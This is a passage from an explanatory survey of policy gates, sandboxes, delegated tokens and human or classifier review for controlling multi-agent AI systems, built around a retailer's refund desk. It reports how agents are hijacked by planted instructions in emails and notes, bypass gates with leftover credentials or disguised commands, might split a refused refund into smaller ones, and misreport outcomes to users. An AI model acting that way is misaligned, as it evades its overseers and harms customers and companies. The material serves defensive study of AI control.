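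The rule can block an email even after the agent corrects it. Suppose the intake agent reads the explanation and writes a new email about Jana's order alone. FORGE blocks this one too, because the other two files are still in the model's history. The retailer could restart the case with fresh sessions for the agents and look up the order by its number, so that the new email would have no path back to the wrong files.

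A more selective policy can avoid some of these denials by tracing each argument of a call. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks with planted instructions, agents completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under a FORGE policy of this kind, compared with 33.2% under a policy that labelled the agent's whole context.

Another option is to check the text itself. Palumbo and colleagues tried this in OpenClaw, a framework for personal assistants. A manager's agent asked whether Alex was free that week, and the private agent drafted an answer that mentioned doctor's appointments and dinner with Alex's parents. A FORGE rule used a language model to check the draft for such details, and blocked it. The private agent then rewrote the draft without access to the original records, giving only the free and busy times. This version could be sent because the rule checked its wording, not where its information came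 from. The drawback is that the check again relies on a language model's judgement, and one missed detail would be a breach of privacy.

### Requiring an approval in the history

The same graph can show whether a required step has happened. In another example from the paper, a coding agent may not publish its changes until every edit has passed a security scan. Each scan has to depend on the edit it covers, so a scan run before the edit doesn't satisfy the rule.

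A multi-agent test applied this idea to approvals. MALADE is a team of five specialised agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. One agent finds representative drugs and another criticises the selection. A third examines each drug using labels that a fourth fetches from a US Food and Drug Administration database. The fifth combines the findings.

Only the label-fetching agent could use the database. It also needed a supervisor's approval in its current session and had to be working for a user with the right role. Each time another agent gave it work, a new session began and the old approval no longer counted.

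Palumbo and colleagues asked the team whether beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack, whether amphotericin B raises the risk of kidney failure, and whether benzodiazepines cause acute liver injury. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and answered each question five times with FORGE and five times without it.

| | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised database accesses | 40 | 0 |
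| Trials that followed the approval rule | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Correct answers | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Mean time per trial | 59.4 seconds | 67.3 seconds |
| Mean cost per trial | $0.059 | $0.071 |

Without FORGE, the agents usually accessed the database without first getting approval. FORGE blocked all 40 attempts to do so, and each time the agent read the explanation, obtained approval and tried again. These extra rounds account for most of the 13% increase in time and the 20% increase in cost. The check itself took a median of less than one millisecond in a separate customer-service benchmark.

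The "supervisor" in this test was a registration tool, and FORGE's message instructed the agent to keep calling the tool until it gave approval. The result is good evidence that a gate can enforce an approval step without spoiling the work, but the test did not measure how well a supervisor would judge the requests, and the agents faced no attacker.

### Translating written policy

Most companies write their policies in prose, and a language model can turn them into rules quickly. In a test in *ActPlane* (2026), coding agents translated 607 written policies into 1,283 lines of rules in 34 minutes. Of these policies, 74% needed no more than two clauses. Two language-model agents then cross-checked the whole set, and people reviewed a random sample of 100.

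It is harder to know whether the rules are right. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), existing systems typically leave the translation to a model and don't validate the result. Ideally the text and the rules would agree in every possible situation, but nobody can check this directly because the text is ambiguous. For example, if the retailer's handbook requires a manager's approval for "large refunds", it is unclear which refunds count as large and whether one approval can cover several. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) also found that ambiguous wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules.

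Giving the model less to write can limit mistakes. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) has the model fill in only a small template, which an ordinary program turns into rules. This prevents malformed rules, though the model can still fill in the template wrongly. *QuadSentinel* (2025) has a model translate the whole policy book before the agents start work, so experts have time to correct the result. Its design makes this review optional, which seems unwise for rules that control payments.

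Palumbo and colleagues check translations for *coverage* (every requirement in the text has at least one rule) and *faithfulness* (every rule has a basis in the text). Their method splits the policy into numbered requirements and makes each rule cite the one it came from, which exposes missing or unsupported rules. A language model then describes each rule in plain English without seeing the original text, and the method compares this description with the requirement. Finally, the rules' decisions on recorded runs have to match those of a language-model judge.

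They tried this five times on an airline's customer-service policy and ran each translation on three new tasks, five times each. A handwritten policy succeeded in all 15 runs. Two of the translations matched it, and the other three succeeded in 14, 13 and 10.

Seven of the eight failures were blocked cancellations in the same task. The airline's policy let customers cancel for any of several reasons. Illness or bad weather mattered only if the customer was relying on travel insurance, but the faulty translations required such a reason, or a fresh confirmation, for every cancellation. All the translations had matched the judge's decisions on every recorded action. The recordings contained only three attempted cancellations, all of which broke the policy, so even a rule that blocked every cancellation would have matched the judge on them.

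The retailer can avoid this trap by testing each rule with actions that should pass as well as actions that should fail. For the $200 limit, it would try refunds of $200 and $200.01, to the original card and to another one. Someone who knows the business should decide which actions should pass, because a translator and a judge based on the same model can make the same mistake about a rule.

### Fixed rules or new rules for each task

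Everything so far assumes that the company writes its rules in advance, which is difficult for a general assistant because its tasks vary so much. Shi and colleagues point out that the assistant has to send an email when the user asks it to update Alice, but an outgoing email may be a leak when the user only wants a summary of unread messages. A fixed policy loose enough for both tasks gives little protection while the assistant is summarizing.

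Some systems therefore have a language model write rules for each task. Conseca, by Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian, does this when the task begins. Software can then enforce the rules exactly, but Palumbo and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the rules match what the user wanted, so they chose to have FORGE's rules set beforehand.

Progent also generates rules from the user's request, and it can revise them as the agent learns more. The revisions are risky because the agent may have just read an attacker's text. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

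*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing new. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Any other revision needs approval. An attacker may therefore fool the model that writes the rules and still not gain a permission, unless the approver agrees to it.

On AgentDojo, 6% of the revisions needed approval. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though software approved every request. It fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. Shi and colleagues also tested a team with a coordinator and six specialists under one policy for the whole team. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it, and the team completed about as many tasks as before.

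*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A language model drafts general rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and past attacks. A solver searches for any situation in which the draft would break a stated safety requirement, and the model revises the draft until the solver finds none. People then review the rules, which stay fixed afterward. For each task, another layer limits the agent to the tools and resources the user's request calls for. While the agents work, a language model may still supply facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, but ordinary code makes the decision.

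Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with Progent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer and often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. These are the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent:

| Controls | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
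| None | 76.7% | 8.6% | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| ActGov with the other benchmark's rules | 10.0% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% | 81.6% | 0.8% |

The completion figures are for tasks without an attack. ActGov did much better than Progent on AgentDyn, but its general rules came from half of that benchmark's test cases, while Progent started each task with no such preparation. When ActGov used rules from the other benchmark, it still stopped every attack but also blocked most of the ordinary work. Fixed rules seem to work well only if their authors have seen the kind of work the agents will do. The model that drafts the rules also matters. In a smaller test without human review, three models drafted rules from the same AgentDyn examples, and the agent completed between 28% and 53% of tasks, depending on which model's rules it followed.

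Fixed rules suit a refund desk. Its cases resemble each other, so the retailer can collect examples, test the rules on them and show an auditor exactly which rules were in force on a given day. Progent and ActGov also assume, like the MasDrift gate, that a trusted user starts each task, which isn't true at the refund desk.

The retailer's leak rule already adapts to each case, because *r* and *c* take new values each time. Generated rules would be more useful when an employee gives the team an unusual job, such as looking for patterns in a month of returns. Progent can apply a company's fixed rules first and use the generated ones only where no fixed rule applies. The job could then have its own limits, and a mistake in them couldn't undo a block the company had set for everyone.

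## Placing the check so that no action goes around it

A rule only limits the actions that reach the gate. If the payments agent also holds the password for the retailer's bank account, it can send money directly and bypass the $200 limit. The retailer therefore has to choose where to put the gate and then close the other routes.

A tool call passes from the agent framework (the harness) to the tool, which may then query a database. These programs all rely on the operating system to open files and network connections. The check can run at any of these points.

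| Position | What the gate can inspect | What it misses | Who can switch it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the agent framework | Tool name, arguments, the agent's session | Anything a program does without a tool call | The agent's developers, and any code in the same process |
| Proxy in front of the tool servers | Tool name and arguments | Direct connections, and tools that run inside the framework | Whoever runs the proxy or controls the network |
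| The tool or database itself | The actual query or payment | The history behind the request, and every other tool | The tool's owner |
| Operating-system sandbox | Files, programs, network addresses | What a call means, such as the sum of a refund | The machine's administrator, or a user who starts the agent without it |

### What each position covers

A gate inside the framework is the easiest to add. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one that attaches to 14 frameworks and pauses each tool call until a server returns a verdict. The gate blocked all 48 attacks in their test and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. It can't stop a call that an agent makes outside those frameworks.

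The framework also has information that the other positions lack. The leak rule in the previous section depends on which messages each model had received, and a proxy that handles only tool calls never gets those messages. The weakness of putting the gate in the framework is that it shares a process with the code it supervises. *Agenra* (2026), a rule language with a gate of this kind, lets agents request actions but not change the policy or issue approvals. According to its design documentation, this boundary doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code running in the same process.

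A proxy avoids that problem by running separately. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a tool server lists its tools and the agent's software sends it requests to run them. Microsoft points out that the protocol doesn't itself check requests against a policy, so the company using the agents has to put a proxy between their software and the tool server. One proxy can serve agents from several developers, none of whom can turn it off.

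The July 2026 version of the protocol makes this easier. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), each web request now carries the tool's name in a header, where a proxy can read it without opening the message. But the arguments are still in the body, so a proxy that reads only headers can't distinguish a $60 refund from a $6,000 one.

Moving a rule from one position to another can also disable it. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, applied one policy inside a framework, at an MCP proxy, at a web proxy and in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. Each run included 1,865 comparisons in which two positions could both express the request and both reached a decision, and the decisions always matched. But unless the operator had told the MCP proxy where each tool sends its data, the system treated a rule about permitted destinations as "not applicable"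 there and allowed the call. Shaw also built the system, so the agreement may not carry over to other products.

A check at the tool applies whichever route a request took. The retailer's payment service could reject any refund larger than the original payment, even if somebody had bypassed the proxy. For databases, *MAP* (2026) checks the queries that a tool server sends, which may differ from what the agent asked for. But each tool needs its own rules, and the payment service can't detect whether a refund began with a poisoned email.

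A sandbox covers the programs that an agent starts, including any of their actions that never appear as tool calls. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where data enters and leaves the host, because a gate on tool calls handles only the actions that an agent declares. *AgentBouncer* (2026) can block one harmful step inside a permitted tool and let the rest continue. For steps its preset list doesn't cover, it relies on a language model, which brings back some of the uncertainty that a gate is meant to remove.

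*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) counts 15 routes by which an agent can act. By its analysis, a basic proxy reliably covers one of them, or three if the company also sends local tool traffic through it. A gate in the framework covers five. The operating system's kernel, the core that controls files, programs and connections, could cover 13. Five routes bypass every gate above the kernel, so more gates there would not close them.

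They then ran 15 actions over four of the routes. A proxy combined with the framework's own permission checks covered all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. A kernel-level control covered seven of those eight and no tool calls. Together, the two would have missed one action. The refund desk needs both types of control, because a proxy can apply the refund rules and a sandbox can stop the agents from going around the proxy.

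### Closing the other routes

Taking away the agents' passwords and keys is the most useful step towards complete mediation, where no action can go around the gate. For example, the gate holds the key to the payment service, and the payments agent can only ask the gate to use it. An attacker who controls the payments agent therefore cannot steal the key from that agent.

There are several ways to keep an agent from using credentials to bypass the check. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a vault that keeps the real credentials and gives callers only a reference to them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) cites MiniScope, which handles requests for a session without giving the agent a reusable credential. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), the systems that the agents want to change reject every credential except the broker's. Without this last condition, an agent could bypass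 the check with an old password from a configuration file if the customer database still accepted it.

Old credentials are easy to overlook. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of an agent that gets email access for one task and keeps it during the next, which doesn't involve email. Microsoft's toolkit doesn't track which credentials an agent holds, so its users need another system to expire them.

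Network restrictions can enforce the same arrangement. In *Stop Means Stop* (2026), the kernel blocks a tool's process from connecting to anything except the gate. Even a leaked password would be hard to use from inside that process, because the process couldn't connect to the bank.

The gate also has to run outside the agent's process, and its rules have to be stored where the agent can't edit them. *Causality Laundering* (2026) meets both conditions with a separate program that is the only path to the tool server. Without these protections, attacks can reach the live system, as two did by accident in the study by Jing described below. Jing was testing them with the sandbox switched off, and they deleted a protected file. A check detected the change, and Jing restored the file.

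Write access can be indirect. Suppose the retailer keeps its policy in the same code repository as its website, and a coding agent maintains the website. That agent could change the refund limit through an ordinary software update. The policy needs its own repository, and a person outside the refund team should approve each change.

### Which agent is asking, and for whom

The refund table gives different permissions to different agents, so the gate has to distinguish between them. It can't rely on a name in the message, because any agent could write "payments agent" there. The client's description of itself in an MCP request has the same weakness. A better method is for the platform that starts each agent to give it a cryptographic key, which the agent's software uses to prove its identity when it connects.

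Many tool servers don't distinguish between the agents that call them. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that some MCP servers check nothing, while many authorise access once and then reuse that authorisation for whichever agent calls next. If the records agent has logged in to a server of the second kind, the intake agent can use the login too.

The gate must identify both the agent and the person whose case the agent is working on. Surapani and colleagues describe how the person's identity gets lost when a coordinator gives another agent a partial description of the task, and that agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user.

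A signed token can carry the missing information. Suppose Jana asks for a refund on a $60 order:

1. Jana logs in to the retailer's website. Ordinary software opens a case and issues a token that covers reading her orders, refunding them and emailing her. It expires after an hour.
2. The coordinator obtains a narrower token for the records agent, which covers reading Jana's orders and nothing else.
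3. The payments agent's token covers one refund of at most $60 on that order.
4. When an agent makes a call, the gate checks the agent's key, the token and every earlier token in the chain. It then applies the retailer's policy as usual.

If *A* stands for the set of actions a token permits, each handoff has to satisfy

*A*(receiving agent) ⊆ *A*(delegating agent) ⊆ *A*(case).

The gate now has the fact it needs for the first row of the refund table. A search that matched all three J. Novaks would fail because the token covers only Jana's customer number, and a poisoned message couldn't widen the search. The login matters because a token based only on an email's sender address would be no more reliable than that address.

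*AGENTCAP* (2026) uses a similar design. Its gate follows the chain from the latest token back to the first, checking each token's signature and limits and whether anyone has revoked it. It never relies on an earlier finding that a token was valid. Separate rules say which types of agent may delegate to which, and how many handoffs they may make.

The alternative is to pass one broad credential along unchanged. *Delegation Without Trust* compared the two approaches in 2,000 simulated cases with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised agent could take all 8,100 actions with the broad credential, but only 1.5 on average with narrowed tokens. Its authors work for a company that sells such controls, but the result follows from the design, because a narrowed token covers only the task at hand, however large the overall system is. Each token was also tied to its agent's key, so a stolen token worked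 only if the attacker could also present the victim's identity.

Companies have to add this confinement themselves. The same paper found that three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, don't provide it by default, and that MCP provides only part of it. Existing login standards don't solve this either. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that the usual method for exchanging tokens can record who is acting for whom but doesn't reduce the permissions at each handoff. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every tool along a chain trace a request back to a person.

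Surapani and colleagues regard narrowing permissions at each handoff as an idea shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. In the MasDrift experiment, a language model narrowed permissions too far, which is a reason for caution. At the refund desk, the same agents do the same jobs every day, so ordinary code can narrow permissions using a fixed table of roles.

### How much each layer stopped

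*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured what several layers add to each other, using a single agent that runs commands and changes files on a Windows computer. A planner proposes an action, a gate outside the model decides whether to allow it, an executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor later reviews the log. Each approval covers one exact action and works only once, which guards against altered and reused approvals.

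The 313 cases comprise 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attacks on approvals and 32 deliberate faults. Jing compared eight configurations, of which these four show the main steps:

| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No control | 98.3% (115 of 117) | 0% |
| Basic gate | 43.6% (51 of 117) | 0% |
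| Full governance layer | 30.8% (36 of 117) | 0% |
| Full layer and sandbox | 7.7% (9 of 117) | 11.1% (6 of 54) |

The attack figures leave out five disguised operations that could not have run on any system. The basic gate matches a command's text against its rules, so it can miss a dangerous command written in an unfamiliar form.

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past the governance layer. Without the sandbox, 30.8% of the attacks in this test would have succeeded, so the gate accounts for only part of the improvement. The sandbox also caused all the false denials. Some tasks passed the gate but failed at the sandbox because the gate allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox blocked. Giving both the same list of folders should prevent many of these false denials.

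The 7.7% figure comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 had an effect, or 7.6%. The close match is partly luck, because the five attacks the model predicted were not the five that worked. A direct comparison is more convincing, since switching the real sandbox off changed 45 of 88 attacks from refused to executed and none the other way.

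The sandbox would probably matter less at the refund desk, whose agents have no command line. A wrongful refund is an ordinary request to the payment service, which a sandbox wouldn't normally block. Jing's study also excludes collusion between agents, so these percentages don't indicate how often a refund would get past the gate if one agent requested it and another supplied false facts to support it.

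In a separate test with no gate, Jing prompted three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times. Across all three, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations, and each let through between 89.8% and 100% of the disguised ones.

In these figures, Jing counts a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request. The prompt required the models to ask, so an attentive reviewer would have stopped some of these operations. The gate's figures follow the same convention, which makes the comparison fairer, although the gate was tested on a larger set of cases. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

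Microsoft's own test of prompt-only rules found a much lower violation rate, 26.67%, on a set of 60 prompts. The rate evidently depends on the test cases and how violations are counted, but even the lower rate is far too high for an agent that issues refunds.

### When the gate can't decide

A gate may be unable to decide because its server is down, its rules haven't loaded or a request contains something it can't process. If it fails closed, it blocks actions and honest customers wait. If it fails open, it lets actions through and the desk keeps running without the control. An attacker who knows that a gate fails open has a reason to crash it.

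In Shaw's system, a few unusual but valid requests caused the coding agent's hook to fail before it had consulted the policy. The hook then refused the call if it was set to fail closed, but left the decision to the coding agent's own permission system if it was set to fail open. Failing open was the default even where the operator had chosen to enforce the policy, so Shaw advises operators to change this setting.

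Microsoft's toolkit refuses an action if an error occurs during the check, but allows everything if nobody has loaded a policy. A developer who forgets the policy files may see a dashboard that labels the agents "governed" while no rule applies to them. Before each experimental run, Toyoda and colleagues attempted an action that the policy prohibited, and started only once the refusal appeared in the log. The retailer could do the same each time it starts the refund agents.

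Designing a gate to fail closed doesn't guarantee that it will. Jing's gate failed closed in 87.5% of the tests with deliberate faults. A programming error also made it refuse every request of two kinds, which at first looked like strictness. An unexplained rise in refusals therefore deserves the same attention as a rise in approvals.

For refunds and outgoing emails, the retailer should fail closed, blocking them whenever the gate is down, because it may not be able to reverse them. A short outage then makes people wait, and a second copy of the gate makes outages less common. Order lookups are harder, because the whole desk stops without them. The retailer could let a backup gate decide on lookups from a recent copy of the rules and tokens, but that copy might still contain a permission that somebody withdrew an hour ago. That risk seems too high for lookups that return customers' addresses.

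The agents also need to be told when an action hasn't happened. When *Kairos* refuses an action it was holding, it notifies the agent so that the agent doesn't carry on as if the action had succeeded. Without that notice, the intake agent might tell Jana that her money is on its way.

### How long the checks take

Published times differ by a factor of more than 10,000, mostly because they measure different things:

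| System | What the time includes | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Delegation Without Trust* | Checking a token and its limits | 0.0026 ms |
| Microsoft's toolkit | Evaluating the rules | Under 0.1 ms |
| Microsoft's toolkit | A checked message between agents on a network | 5–50 ms |
| *AEGIS* | Intercepting a call and reaching a verdict | 8.3 ms (median) |
| Shaw, inside the framework | The whole decision, including the log entry | 39.5 ms (median) |
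| Shaw, web proxy | The same, through the proxy | 54.7 ms (median) |
| Shaw, MCP proxy | The same, through the proxy | 91.8 ms (median) |

Evaluating the rules takes almost no time. Most of the delay comes from moving the request between programs and recording the decision. Three checks at Shaw's slowest position would still add less than 0.3 seconds to a refund, while Yuan and colleagues put a single language model response at 1 to 30 seconds. Verifying the agents' tokens also adds little. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for signed delegation, accounted for 0.086% of the total time in a real multi-agent system.

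Checks slow a busy database more noticeably. *MAP* increased median query time by only 1.5%, but it increased 99th-percentile query time by 39.6% and reduced the number of queries the database could handle per second by 13.6%.

A gate can also slow down as its records accumulate. Jing's gate took 4 to 6 ms with an empty log, but finding a recent approval took 164 ms once the log held 50,000 lines. Searching backwards from the newest entry cut the search time to 0.83 ms. At 1,000 actions a day, the refund desk would reach 50,000 lines within 50 days, so a speed test on the first day would miss the problem.

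## Sending an action to one reviewer

A gate applies its rules in milliseconds, but a person may take hours to answer. While an escalated action waits, the system has to save the unfinished work and resume it once the reviewer decides.

Suppose Jana asks for a $340 refund on a coffee machine and wants the money on a different card from the one she paid with. The retailer's table sends this refund to one reviewer.

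### The steps of an escalation

1. The gate holds the refund. The payments agent has written its tool call, but nothing has reached the payment service. In OpenAI's kit for building agents, the whole run pauses at this point. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the request appears at the top level even if the call came from an agent nested inside another.
2. The software saves the team's state, including the messages so far and the pending call. It needs durable storage, because the program may restart before anyone answers. LangGraph, an agent framework from LangChain, files the state under a thread ID. Resuming under a different ID starts an empty case.
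3. The gate picks a reviewer from a list that the agents can't edit. A coding agent usually asks the user who set the task. The refund desk can't ask Jana to approve her own refund, so it asks a supervisor who may authorise that sum and has had no part in the case.
4. The supervisor receives the request and the evidence.
5. The supervisor approves or refuses, or the deadline passes.
6. After an approval, the software reloads the state and the gate checks the refund again, since a colleague may have refunded the same order by phone in the meantime. The approval covers this refund and no other. After a refusal or a timeout, the refund doesn't run, and the software tells the agents so.

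When LangGraph resumes after a pause, it reruns the whole step that contained the pause, so if that step emails Jana an acknowledgement before asking for approval, she gets the email twice. LangChain therefore advises putting the pause at the start of a step or in a step of its own.

A refusal can also be ambiguous, since the supervisor may object to the new card or to any refund at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, recommends letting people distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. In OpenAI's Codex, a denial comes with an instruction not to seek the same outcome by a workaround, and the agent must find a materially safer way or ask the user (OpenAI, *Auto-review*). Without an instruction like this, an agent might respond to a refused $340 refund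 by trying two of $170.

### Silence and waiting

If nobody answers by the deadline, the refund should not run, just as it doesn't run when the gate is down. Otherwise an attacker could send a request at 3 a.m. or flood the queue, then wait for the deadline to pass.

A timeout still isn't a judgement on the request. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't show that the action is unsafe. The retailer could likewise record "no decision", pass the request to a second supervisor and tell Jana that her refund is under review.

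A paused run in LangGraph can wait indefinitely, so the retailer has to set the deadline itself. If a request is forgotten, a supervisor who later clears the old queue may approve a refund based on facts that have since changed. An example from Cloudflare holds an expense claim for up to seven days and logs who approved it.

Treating silence as refusal produces false denials. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, put a stronger model into the automatic reviewer of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model declined to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reviewer's second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. In one set of tasks, Claude Code blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23 with the usual model. Urgent protective actions, such as freezing a hijacked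 account, are better placed in the allow tier, where they don't have to wait for approval.

Only the work that depends on the reviewer's answer has to stop. The refund team can continue with other customers' cases in separate sessions. In Jana's case, the records agent can check whether the warehouse has received the coffee machine, but the intake agent can't tell her the money is on its way. If two actions in a case are waiting at once, the software has to match each answer to the right request, which LangChain does by giving each pause an ID. Stopping the whole run, as OpenAI's kit does, is slower but makes an agent less likely to act before approval arrives.

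### What the reviewer needs to see

Jana's request could look like this:

| Item | What the supervisor reads |
| --- | --- |
| Exact action | Refund $340 for order 5120 to the card ending 0922 |
| Reason for the hold | Jana paid with the card ending 7781 |
| Origin of the data | The sum comes from the order database, and the new card number from an email |
| Effect | $340 goes to a card that Jana has never used here |
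| Can staff undo it? | Not once the cardholder has withdrawn the money |
| Missing evidence | The warehouse has no record of a return |

The intake agent might have summarised the case as "Jana's old card has expired, so please refund her new one." That may be true, a mistake, or a thief's story. The agent wrote the summary after reading the email, so text that misled the agent can mislead the supervisor through it. Agents also misreport without an attacker, as when the MasDrift team told its user that nothing had gone to the school. The supervisor can read the summary as a claim, but the gate should supply the facts from its own records.

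Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the evidence matters. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv and ask to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

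Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four formats:

| What the reviewer received | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
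| The same facts, with the relevant history linked to the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last format showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. A monitor derived this from recorded tool calls, without using the agent's account, and marked gaps in the record.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Linking the facts may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two formats could be from 19.7 points fewer violations approved to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either format. Even with the best format, reviewers approved almost a quarter of all violations, although they had every fact they needed.

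Technical details don't help a reviewer who can't tell what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, users had allowed actions to run without review, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

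### How deployed systems ask

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen of them paused for approval while the agent worked. Their designs differed in several ways:

| Design choice | Common form | Other forms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people approve | One command or tool call (Claude Code, Manus) | A whole plan or code change (Devin) |
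| When the agent pauses | At each action that no rule allows (Claude Code's manual mode) | Only when an action would leave the sandbox (Codex, GitHub Copilot) |
| Possible answers | Allow or deny, often with "always allow" | Edit the arguments (LangChain) or add comments (Devin) |
| What the prompt contains | A bare question (ChatGPT Actions) or the raw command (Claude Code) | An explanation of the risk (Gemini CLI) or the exact changes to a file (Devin) |

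The survey found that prompts to approve plans and file changes were the most informative, while the more frequent prompts to approve single commands usually gave the least information. This is a problem because Hossain's volunteers did worst with a short description.

Products mainly reduced the number of prompts by letting agents do more without asking. Each click on "always allow" permits every later action of that kind, and few products let users narrow their permissions again. Salerno and colleagues add that somebody who keeps approving an action may just be tired of being asked, so software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. A sandbox is a better way to cut prompts, if it is set up correctly. Anthropic reported that its sandbox removed 84% of Claude Code's prompts.

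Wang and colleagues also found no product that relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and took this as evidence that people are indispensable. Vendors have since moved toward using models as reviewers. OpenAI released a model reviewer for Codex in April 2026, and Anthropic made its own the default for individual and team subscribers in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's reviewer is now the default on every plan.

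### Anthropic's test of human reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents evidence from a coding study of 1,053 paid testers, who were hired through a research vendor and worked in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

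The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that reviews actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
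| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

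In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same article reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans before answering. It doesn't show that they are better at noticing danger in plans, because they may reject a plan when they want the work done differently.

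The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, and reviewing prompts interrupted the task they thought they were there to do. The refund supervisor's job, by contrast, is to review refunds, and a wrongful one costs the supervisor's employer money. The supervisor also gets only perhaps thirty requests a day, each with a stated reason for the hold. These differences should help the supervisor catch wrongful refunds, but a fraudulent refund can look just like an honest one, whereas the command the testers reviewed was clearly dangerous.

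Hossain's volunteers blocked 45% of violations even with the shortest description, but they had more reason to be suspicious because half of their requests were violations. Neither study tested trained reviewers of rare, costly actions. The 13.6% figure is therefore good evidence against relying on frequent prompts in the middle of other work, but the retailer can't use it to estimate how many bad refunds its supervisor would miss.

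### A classifier as the first reviewer

Claude Code applies fixed rules before the classifier runs. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a rule can block an action or require a person to decide. Routine actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, skip the classifier. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

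In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the tools. This is so the agent can't talk the classifier into an approval, and instructions hidden in a web page or file can't reach it directly. But the classifier may be unable to tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job 123, for instance, the classifier can't check whether an earlier search listed that job as the user's.

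The review has two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again and reasons before it answers. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Actions beyond the user's request missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
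| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
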